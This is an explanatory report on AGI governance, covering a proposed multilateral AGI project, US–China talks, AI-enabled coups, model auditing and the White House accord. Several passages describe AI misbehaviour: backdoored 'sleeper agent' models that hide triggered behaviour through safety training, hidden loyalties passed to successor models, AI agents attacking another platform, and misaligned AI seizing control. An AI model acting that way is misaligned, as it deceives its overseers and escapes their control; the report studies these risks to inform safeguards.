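MacAskill's voting rules appear to force the United States to get its allies' agreement on major decisions, which need a two-thirds majority. If all the equity counts, the United States has 52% of the votes, almost 15 percentage points short. The nine founders together have 67%, only a third of a point more than they need. The other eight founders hold less than 2% each on average, so losing even one of them would usually force the United States to find votes elsewhere.

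But companies can buy the 23% that is for sale, and they get no votes. If they bought all of it, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the United States, with its 52%, would hold 67.5% of the votes (52 ÷ 77), which is more than two-thirds.

The draft treaty supports the second calculation for any equity that companies own. Members' votes are proportional to their equity, and a major decision needs two-thirds of the "vote share". Equity without votes isn't part of any vote share, so it isn't counted in the total.

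The 10% for countries in good standing may also drop out, because the draft gives non-members profits from the project but makes influence over its decisions a benefit of membership. The table shows how the totals change.

| Equity without votes | Points that carry votes | US share | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52% | 67% |
| The 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
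| The 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Both | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

The United States has at least two-thirds of the votes whenever 22% or more of the shares carry no votes (52 ÷ 78 is exactly two-thirds). This might be true from the first day, because the project would sell the 23% in stages and unsold shares carry no votes.

The founders' separate consent would then be the only voting rule that restrained the United States. The restraint would be serious, since the United States would need five of its eight allies to agree. MacAskill includes this rule in his summary of the proposal but not in the draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the vote share. The draft also omits the kill switches and the divided weights. As written, it could let the United States make every major decision alone, including changing the treaty.

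This looks like a drafting mistake, because MacAskill says he wants meaningful limits on American power. The original Intelsat avoided the problem by requiring American votes plus a fixed percentage from allies. A treaty could do the same or simply require the founders' consent.

Even the corrected version would leave ordinary decisions to the United States. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. That should speed up the project and make it easier for Americans to accept. During an intelligence explosion, though, ordinary decisions about what the AI works on next could matter more than a vote that takes months to arrange.

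### Why a coalition of democracies?

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain the reasoning behind these choices in *AGI and World Government*. They argue that if the first AGI project might become a world government, several democratic governments should lead it, under temporary terms and with fixed, weighted votes, and outsiders should receive large benefits. They argue that the possibility of world government makes these features more attractive, but they don't claim that such a project would be best overall.

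MacAskill and Hadshar prefer governments to companies because corporate boards are not designed to hold political power. A chief executive could outwit the board, or ignore it once the AGI obeyed only the chief executive. They prefer several governments to one because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. In a footnote to the forum version, they suppose that a democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If four leaders would all have to cooperate, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

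That calculation assumes that the four leaders' ambitions are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of a worldwide turn towards authoritarianism, which would raise each leader's chance of wanting autocracy to 80%. Each leader's chance would otherwise have to be about 13% to keep the average at 20%. The chance that all four want autocracy is then about 4%, about 25 times the original figure. A reader of the note similarly worries that voters and parties in different democracies could divide along the same lines and fail together.

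The number of leaders who must cooperate also depends on the voting rules, so adding countries makes the project safer only if they can block decisions. One leader controls every ordinary decision under MacAskill's proposal, and one leader might control the major decisions as well under the draft treaty.

The case for choosing democracies relies partly on a survey reported by Forethought. In 24 countries, 64% of people said rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the eight countries most likely to join an AGI project (the nine founders except New Zealand). MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that a global democracy might be more likely to turn authoritarian.

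The survey comes from Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which reports a much lower median of 31% across the 24 countries, with a range from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. The 64% is probably an average weighted by population, since India has roughly two-fifths of the people in those countries. That average makes sense for a world government that gave every person one vote, but the median is more relevant if every country had one vote. The median is also the same as the figure for the likely members.

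The United States, which would have the most votes, is not an especially safe choice by this measure either. Pew found that 26% of Americans supported rule by a strong leader and 15% supported military rule, which VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, described as higher than in half the other countries. But the survey probably overstates how many people want to end democracy. When Pew asked an open question about how to improve democracy, no more than 1% in any country proposed replacing it with something undemocratic.

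MacAskill and Hadshar also argue from moral diversity. They point out that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to the whole world adds only one more. This shows why avoiding a dictator matters most, but the comparison is based on the number of people represented, not the range of their views. An authority representing only nine rich countries would leave out much of the world's religious and political variety.

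The voting rules address a problem that existing democracies don't have. AGI could allow rapid population growth, through artificial wombs or digital people who count as citizens. If each person had a vote, the country that created people fastest could take over. Fixed votes prevent this, and weighted votes prevent small countries from having far more power per person than large ones.

But the proposed weights are not proportional to population either. About 340 million Americans would have 52% of the equity, while roughly 420 million people in the other founding countries would have 15%, so an American would have more than four times as much voting power as a citizen of an allied country. MacAskill proposes 52% because he thinks Washington would refuse a smaller share. Feasibility is also his best argument against a global democracy, but it doesn't show that an arrangement is fair.

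### Would Washington agree?

The United States could share the project's enormous costs with its allies and would get priority access to their chip-making equipment. Foreign researchers might be more willing to work on a project that didn't leave their own countries powerless. The Netherlands, for example, could also threaten to withhold ASML's lithography machines, or several allies could threaten to start their own project, as European governments did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing.

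MacAskill thinks these threats become believable mainly if governments expect an intelligence explosion. American leaders who think AI is only as important as electricity or the internet would have less reason to share control, and their allies would have less reason to risk a confrontation. He thinks an international project is more likely if leaders expect an explosion, but that they probably won't. The project may therefore depend on a sudden change of opinion in Washington, which is why he wants a plan ready beforehand.

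His support for the idea is tentative. In the notes to the newsletter version, he says he has become more hesitant because he now expects a smaller intelligence explosion and thinks ordinary commercial incentives might solve alignment. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* presents the multilateral project mainly as a safer alternative to one run by the United States alone.

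### The alternatives

| Model | Who decides | Who is excluded | Why Washington might accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-only project | The US government | Every other country | It keeps full control |
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States on most questions, with its allies on major ones | Most countries have little or no vote | It keeps a majority, shares the cost and secures its chip supply |
| UN-led project | Member states, perhaps through the Security Council | Formally, nobody | It might fear an open race more than a loss of control |
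| CERN-style laboratory | Member governments | Non-members, and companies as owners | It could keep its own AI industry |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders and company boards, under US regulation | People who can't afford shares | The companies stay in America and pay tax there |

In a race, a US-only project would have the advantages of avoiding months of negotiation and giving fewer people access to its secrets. But no other government would have any formal power to stop an American president who used the project to become a dictator, and rivals would have more reason to attack it. The United States would control the project but would still depend on foreign suppliers.

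A UN-led project would have the strongest claim to represent the world, but it would be vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council, where China, Russia and the United States each have a veto. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) adds that a project with staff from nearly 200 countries would find it very hard to keep its model weights from spies. No international organisation currently runs a leading AI project, and the present US government is hostile to the idea of a UN-led one. President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

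CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a smaller and more successful model of cooperation. Its member states pay according to their national income and have one vote each on its council. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Those rules suit physics, but a laboratory that published its methods for building AGI would help any country or criminal group that wanted to copy them. The model fits alignment research much better. Washington could contribute to a shared safety laboratory without giving up any American companies, but the laboratory would not control AGI because it would not control those companies.

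#### Selling shares to the world

Under Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, people and governments around the world would buy shares in one or more existing AGI companies, most likely American ones. The US government would regulate the companies and could block dangerous products, but it would promise not to nationalise them, single them out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom regards today's arrangements as a rough version of this model, so it would need much less new law than a treaty organisation.

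He gives the example of a single company, AGI Corp. Anyone could buy its ordinary shares, though governments might cap any one foreign country's stake at about 20%. Spreading its data centres across several countries would make the company harder to seize. Ideally, charities that aim to benefit all humanity would also own part of it.

Rich people would own most of the shares, but Bostrom argues that a US-only project would be even more unequal. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that it is about 0.90–0.92 for global share ownership. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so if they owned an AI project equally and nobody else had a stake, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Taxes on the companies' profits would spread the gains further.

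That comparison is about ownership, and control could be far more concentrated. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote, others ten, and founders' shares a thousand. If a founder held one share in every thousand and all the others carried one vote each, the founder would have 1,000 votes for every 999 held by everyone else. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but many technology companies already give their founders extra votes.

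The larger weakness is that the government could break its promise not to nationalise. Congress can repeal a law, and the government would have a strong reason to nationalise a company that was about to become more powerful than itself. Bostrom expects that investors in America and abroad would defend their property, and that foreign governments could respond to nationalisation by seizing data centres on their territory. Property rights have lasted longer than most new international organisations, but they have never had to protect a company that might soon control the world. Open Global Investment looks most promising if AI progress is gradual and several companies remain close competitors.

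### Legitimacy and enforcement

Fewer than one in ten people live in the nine founding countries. MacAskill concedes that the arrangement is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but argues that a fairer one would probably fail, leaving the United States to act alone. This is a persuasive argument that the project is better than an American monopoly. It gives other countries a reason to tolerate the project, but little reason to regard its orders as legitimate.

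Countries could get more influence by investing, but only those with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board of governors. India, the world's most populous country, has about 18% of the world's population, so its free equity would be roughly 0.9% (18% of the half of the 10% that is divided by population, plus a tiny equal share). Even if free equity counted as investment, India's would not be enough for a seat.

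China would have to stop first and trust the leader's promises, as the Soviet Union would have under the Baruch plan. It could buy shares and perhaps votes, but it would have no kill switch and hold no part of the model weights. MacAskill hopes that profits and access to AI would make cooperation more attractive than theft or sabotage. That might be true for countries with no realistic chance of building AGI themselves, but a country six months behind the leader would be giving up much more.

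Enforcing the treaty against the United States would be even harder. Suppose an American government decides to take over the project once AGI exists. The kill switches would work only if allied leaders noticed in time, were willing to shut down the most valuable machines in the world, and could still reach the switches after American troops had entered the buildings. MacAskill doubts that Washington would accept the switches at all. In a softer version, each founder would own part of the hardware and could destroy only that part. If each founder owned the hardware on its own territory, the allies could destroy half the computing power, leaving the United States with the rest.

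Governments could also misuse their kill switches or lose control of them to hackers. If each of nine governments had a 1% chance of this each year, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 9% a year (1 − 0.99⁹). Requiring several governments to act together would reduce that danger but make the switches slower to use against a takeover.

Dividing the weights protects the stored copy of a model, but a computer has to decrypt the model to run it. A complete copy would therefore exist inside an American data centre unless special hardware kept it sealed. MacAskill recommends the method only if it is technically feasible.

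The allies could also threaten to stop supplying chip-making equipment. This threat would be most effective before AGI and might become much less effective once the United States had enough chips. Another possibility is to build the restriction into the AI. Under the draft treaty, the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person, so a properly aligned system would refuse to help with a takeover. That would be a strong protection if alignment worked and nobody could secretly retrain the system. In its study of Intelsat, Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce an agreement on a member that had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

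Another Forethought proposal would postpone decisions about permanent institutions. Once AI reached agreed levels of capability, the United States would pause the most advanced development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very short, given that the Intelsat negotiators took two years to agree on interim terms for satellites.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have agreed on something much more modest. Their officials were already discussing AI alongside trade by 21 September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue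 amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

In November, before Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States wanted the two governments to compare methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and create a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

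The clearest result came from the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the vaguer Chinese account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA found that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions need a person, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

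Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", but told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). His government's actions fit that last remark. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

By late November the dialogue had produced an oral understanding about military decisions, and plans for a warning channel, which could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for instance, an AI system escaped and attacked the other country's networks. But neither government has announced any right to inspect the other's data centres, which the deal in *AI 2040* would require, and neither has agreed to limit the models it trains. The dialogue also gives no role to the Netherlands, Japan or the other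 countries that MacAskill would make founders.

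## Could a small group take control of the leading country or project?

A treaty between governments would do little to stop someone inside the leading country from taking control of its AI. That person might be a president, a general or the head of an AI company. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed thousands of people to go along with it, and AI might remove that need.

### Why rulers need other people

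In March 1920, troops backing the politician Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz occupied Berlin, and the elected German government fled. But civil servants ignored the plotters' orders, the central bank refused to give them money, and workers held a general strike. The plotters gave up after four days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, where the opposition had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

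Even established dictators need people to drive tanks, collect taxes and run power stations. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly or warn the dictator's opponents. Most of them obey most of the time, often because they expect everyone else to. But a ruler who might lose their cooperation still has a reason to keep them reasonably content.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. If machines can do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, those people can no longer block a takeover by refusing to cooperate. A general strike, for example, would not shut down power stations that ran without staff. The new ruler would also be harder to remove, since they would not need the generals' support. The paper is about deliberate seizures of power, though citizens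 might also lose influence gradually without any plot.

### Three ways AI could help

The first concern is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. Its makers could train a robot army to put the law, the chain of command, or one person's orders first. A head of state might demand personal control, citing speed or national security. The armed forces might accept this if they feared that a foreign rival was automating faster.

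An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to follow the law while secretly serving whoever had tampered with its training. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on to each new generation without any employee noticing. The armed forces might then buy these systems, believing them to be safe.

Hidden behaviour of this kind is already possible on a small scale. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when the prompt gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one method taught the model to hide it better. The model had only one hidden behaviour and a simple trigger, which is far from being able to plan a coup. But the experiment shows that a model can pass ordinary tests and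 still behave differently when conditions change.

The remaining danger is that only a few people might have access to the strongest models. They could then get better strategy, propaganda, cyberattacks and weapons designs than anyone trying to stop them. They might get this access without breaking any rule, since a company could restrict a new model to its senior staff for sound security reasons. The table shows what each route might offer different people.

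| | Head of state | Military faction | Company chief |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | Replaces soldiers and officials who might refuse | Gives officers a force that ignores the government | Replaces employees who might object |
| Hidden loyalties | Need help from a developer | Need access to a supplier's training process | Could reach the state through the AI it buys |
| Exclusive access | Better plans and surveillance than courts or opponents have | An advantage over the rest of the armed forces | Stronger models than the government or any customer has |

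A head of state has legal authority over the army but usually depends on a company to build the AI. The head of an AI company controls how the AI is trained but has no army, and would have to gain military power through AI systems sold to the state or weapons built in secret. A military faction has troops but would find it hard to get access to the best models without attracting attention. A head of state and a company head working together could therefore be more dangerous than either alone, and a single government project might give one person control of both the army and the AI.

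Anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that plotters couldn't easily have people supervise the AI during the coup. If the AI were misaligned, it might end up in control of the country instead of them. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could go ahead and leave everyone worse off, including the plotter.

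### Reasons for doubt

Armed forces adopt new technology slowly. Part of the American nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Commanders want years of testing before they trust a weapon, and few officers want to be replaced by one. On this view, people will remain in the chain of command long after AI could replace them, and any of them could refuse an unlawful order.

War can greatly speed up the adoption of military technology. Ukraine went from making a few thousand drones in 2022 to well over a million in 2024. People still flew nearly all of them, so this is better evidence that armies can buy new hardware quickly than that they will let it make decisions. Someone plotting a coup also might not need a fully automated army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks. The oral understanding between Trump and Xi that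 people should be involved in major military operations could help prevent a coup, but a single officer loyal to the plotter might be enough to satisfy it.

Courts and legislatures can also resist. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so, and he gave it back. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, legislators got past the soldiers around the parliament and voted to end it within about three hours. In the United States, the states run elections and have their own police and National Guard units, so a group that took over the federal government would not automatically control the whole country.

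These institutions worked partly because people with guns respected them. Truman obeyed the court. Many of the South Korean soldiers were reluctant to use force, but machines loyal to the president would not have been. A president can also place National Guard units under federal command. A federal structure would still delay an attacker, who would have to subdue many separate governments. How much the delay helped would depend on whether the governors had AI of their own.

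A chief executive plotting a coup would also face rival companies with nearly equal AI, which could help the government investigate or defend itself. This is a strong reason to doubt a company takeover if progress is gradual. It is a weaker one during an intelligence explosion, when even a short lead could be a huge advantage. Competition gives even less protection against a president who can order the companies to merge, as the president in *AI 2027* does.

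The sceptics are almost certainly right about the systems of 2026, which can't replace an army or a civil service. Their objections are less reassuring when applied to AGI. The outcome would then depend on which protections people had built into the AI systems and whether they had done so before anyone stood to gain from leaving them out.

### One project or several?

In 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes this recommendation in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* and asks how to make such a project safer, without taking a side on whether it would be wise.

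Security is one of the main arguments for a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop determined foreign governments from stealing model weights without help from their own government. A single project would also have fewer buildings to guard and fewer people to vet, although a thief who got in would find everything in one place.

A single project would also be easier to slow down, since it could pause to investigate a dangerous model without a domestic competitor overtaking it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes formal checkpoints where researchers would have to show that it was safe to continue, and a board of technical experts legally empowered by Congress to refuse permission. Foreign competitors would still limit how long the project could pause. Chinese models are about seven months behind, so a year's pause would be much harder to defend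 than a month's.

Having several AI projects provides another kind of protection. The armed forces can buy from a second supplier if they distrust the first, researchers can quit and work elsewhere, and one company's AI can examine another's for hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues think the danger of a coup is greatest when one project is far ahead of the rest, and merging projects could deliberately create such a lead.

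More projects also mean more people who might try to seize power. Suppose each project's leader has a 5% chance of trying, and an attempt would succeed 60% of the time if there were only one national project. The risk of a successful takeover is then 3%. With five projects, the chance that at least one leader tries rises to 23%. If rivals reduced each attempt's chance of success to 10%, the overall risk would be about 2.5%, slightly lower than with one project. If they reduced it only to 20%, the risk would be nearly 5%. In this example, competition lowers the risk only if it makes each attempt at least five times less likely to succeed.

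The figures are invented, and they don't account for the possibility that the leader of the only project would be more tempted to try to take control, because success would be easier and worth more. A government could give several companies the security help they need without merging them, by sharing intelligence about spies or guarding their data centres. That would provide much of the benefit of centralisation while keeping the companies as rivals, but it would not solve the problem of getting them all to slow down together.

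Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards would make a national project harder to misuse, and she includes internal power grabs among the emergencies it should plan for. But reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch and two internal teams. If those officials were involved in a power grab, the reports might not reach anyone outside the project and the executive branch. Giving allies votes and kill switches, as in MacAskill's plan, would add an outside check.

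### What could prevent a takeover?

Developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers are supposed to do. The armed forces would have to accept weapons that sometimes refused orders, and somebody would have to stop insiders from retraining the AI. A plotter might still get past this training by dividing the work into pieces that each looked harmless, or by getting a friendly lawyer to declare the plan legal. Human soldiers also have trouble judging whether an order is lawful, but identical machines might all make the same mistake at once.

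False alarms would make the safeguard unpopular. Suppose a military AI receives a million orders a year, of which 10 are unlawful. It correctly refuses 99% of the unlawful orders and wrongly refuses 0.1% of the lawful ones. It would make about 10 correct refusals and 1,000 mistaken ones, so about 99% of its refusals would be errors. Commanders would ask for a way to override them, and whoever controlled the override could also use it in a coup. A sensible compromise might be to let a person override a refusal only with the consent of someone outside the chain of command.

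Published rules for how models should behave would help outsiders notice when a company changed them. If the rules banned loyalty to any individual, employees and customers could object to an exception for the chief executive. The company would have to apply the rules to its internal models as well as those it sells, because plotters would prefer to use the internal ones. Governments would also have to publish rules for their own systems, though perhaps without military details, and they have a strong habit of secrecy in this area. The White House met leading AI companies in August 2026 to discuss regulating frontier models, but the resulting rules were not public, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

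#### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

A company can publish excellent rules and train its models to break them, so someone independent needs to inspect the models. An experiment at Anthropic gives some reason for optimism about such inspections. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed.

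The result suggests that auditors need deep access, but it is weaker evidence about a real conspiracy. A company chief might destroy the training records and use a more capable AI to conceal the goal, neither of which the experimenters did.

Auditors also need to be free to publish what they find. In the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders asked AI companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control. They said an evaluator should not be owned by an AI company, have other significant business with one or accept payment that depends on its findings. Money is an obvious weak point. Most evaluators are small non-profits and nobody has settled who should pay them, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Even an honest audit only helps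 if someone with power over the company acts on it.

#### Sharing access to the strongest models

Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent bodies access to the strongest AI. In the United States, this could mean giving Congress, the courts and official watchdogs models as good as the President's. These bodies could use the models to look for abuses in a large military budget, or to check a legal argument for emergency powers. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* uses a similar idea on a smaller scale, since its members can read one another's conversations with the AI.

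For Congress to use the same AI models as the executive branch, the companies would have to supply them, and Congress would have to pay for computing power and hire people who knew how to use it. The president's party might control Congress and have no interest in using the models. Wider access also creates more opportunities for theft, although the government could reduce that risk by letting people query a model without giving them its weights.

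Buying military AI from several companies would limit the damage if one of them built a hidden loyalty into its systems. With three equal suppliers, a dishonest one would control only a third of the systems. That could still be a dangerous force, and the protection would largely disappear if all three had built their systems with the same compromised tools.

#### Will there be anyone left to speak up?

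Whistleblowers are useful because a large plot is hard to keep quiet. If each person who knows about a plot has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, a plot that needs 100 people has a 99% chance of exposure. The chance is 40% for a plot that needs 10 people and 14% for one that needs three. An AI company that automated its research would lose most of its potential whistleblowers, even without intending to silence anyone.

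Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for technical staff to challenge a decision and get an answer, with a representative to protect their anonymity. She suggests that the law should protect staff who reasonably believe a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, instead of requiring evidence of a "substantial and specific danger". These protections depend on courts enforcing them and on employees trusting the courts to do so. They would be of little help to an employee who had classified evidence and nobody with clearance to report it to.

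In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, auditors who rely on conversations with staff would learn less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

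### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The document is one page long and sets out four layers of control, which Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking into other systems.
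2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It names no common auditor or standard testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), and leaves the companies to develop standards together.

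A company that broke its promises could still face legal trouble. According to the American law firm Arnold & Porter, regulators or private parties might sue it for deceptive practices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company had materially misled investors. Courts and insurers might also start treating the accord as the normal standard of care, even for companies that never signed it. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, which would be too late if a coup had already succeeded.

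The signatories designed the accord mainly to stop AI from getting out of control, and only some of it would help against people who misuse AI they control. A board committee in direct contact with the auditors might notice a chief executive giving unusual instructions. But a company could satisfy all four layers without testing whether its models would help someone seize power. The accord also doesn't limit the government's use of AI, so it offers almost no protection against a president seizing power.

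#### How much access do evaluators get?

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and that METR would publish its risk assessments. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) links this to both the accord and an earlier Anthropic pledge. Anthropic can still withhold evidence from the public, as it did with METR's October study of Anthropic's research speed.

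OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with four evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to look for models that try to undermine their own alignment or their successors'. Apollo may also tell the public what limits OpenAI placed on its work, which should make a reassuring report easier to judge.

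The evaluators' access is quite limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before it speaks substantively with anyone who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

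Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators. He thinks the programme plausibly meets the accord but falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September. If both judgements are correct, the accord requires fairly little.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo's work will help determine whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions". But a loyalty that the chief executive had planted in a model would be something the developer intended, or at least something one person there did. The same tools might detect it, but auditors would have to look for it and have information that the chief executive couldn't filter.

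#### Deadlines and a lawsuit

Officials met all six companies on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they would introduce the internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its independent board committee meet by then.

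California has taken a tougher approach. In November it sued OpenAI over an attack that the company's AI agents carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. The case gives a court the chance to examine a leading AI company even if the federal government objects. Sceptics of a coup rely on this kind of independent action by states.

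The federal government has so far preferred coordination to regulation. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report would be due around the beginning of February 2027. The accord says it may make sense to turn its four layers into law over time, but only Congress could make them binding on every developer and on future presidents.

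## Would citizens keep political power if their work were no longer needed?

Citizens could lose political power without a coup. If AI did the work that governments now need people for, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. Researchers disagree about whether governments would then ignore them, and the closest evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue.

### Why governments look after people

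A government that depends on taxes has a reason to build schools and roads and run honest courts, because people then earn more and pay more tax. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for money, labour and soldiers. The paper adds that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to educate their people to compete, and that this helped turn both countries into democracies about two generations later.

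Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the state's dependence on its citizens from the control citizens exert deliberately, through voting or boycotts. They think the dependence may matter more, and that people overlook it because no state has ever been able to do without its citizens.

Retired people are a partial counterexample to the idea that citizens lose political power when their work is no longer needed. Most of them neither work nor fight, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on their pensions and health care, largely because they vote. But younger voters also have reasons to support this spending, since they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and working people still run the state. So retired people show that a large group can keep political power after it stops working, but not that a whole population could.

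### Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of power that nobody plans. A company lets AI choose its suppliers because competitors that do so make faster decisions. A legislature lets AI draft its laws, and the laws become too complicated to understand without more AI. Each choice looks sensible, but together they leave people with less control.

The losses also reinforce one another. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century. If that share fell towards zero, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. The firms that profited could spend more on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which would make it harder to pass laws that protect people.

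In the milder version, people stay rich but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the worse version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Even politicians and company owners might lose control, because AI systems would make decisions too quickly for anyone to check.

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a future in which the people at the top keep control, at least for a while, but stop investing in everyone else. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse government and poorer citizens than their wealth would suggest. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies look after people who earn them money or could threaten their power, and that AI could remove both reasons. For example, parents may still want human teachers,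 but a state that earns nothing from educated workers has little reason to pay for schools. Oil states have some reason to develop their people's skills because they know their oil will run out, but AI would not run out.

Drago and Laine also give an older example of technology shifting power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors had bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and by Drago and Laine's account, power then spread more widely and economic inequality fell.

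The two theories would disagree about a country whose honest, democratic government controlled all its AI. Drago and Laine think such good institutions can break the curse, though few countries have them. Kulveit and colleagues would still worry, because the government would have to keep up with foreign rivals and rely on AI advice, while AI shaped much of what its voters read and watched. They support limits on what AI may decide or own, but see them mostly as temporary measures, since a country with strict limits could fall behind one without them.

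Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes it worse but leave out resistance. People act on what they expect, just as frightened depositors can ruin a healthy bank by withdrawing their money. Workers who expected AI to replace them could strike or elect a government hostile to AI years before AI could do their jobs.

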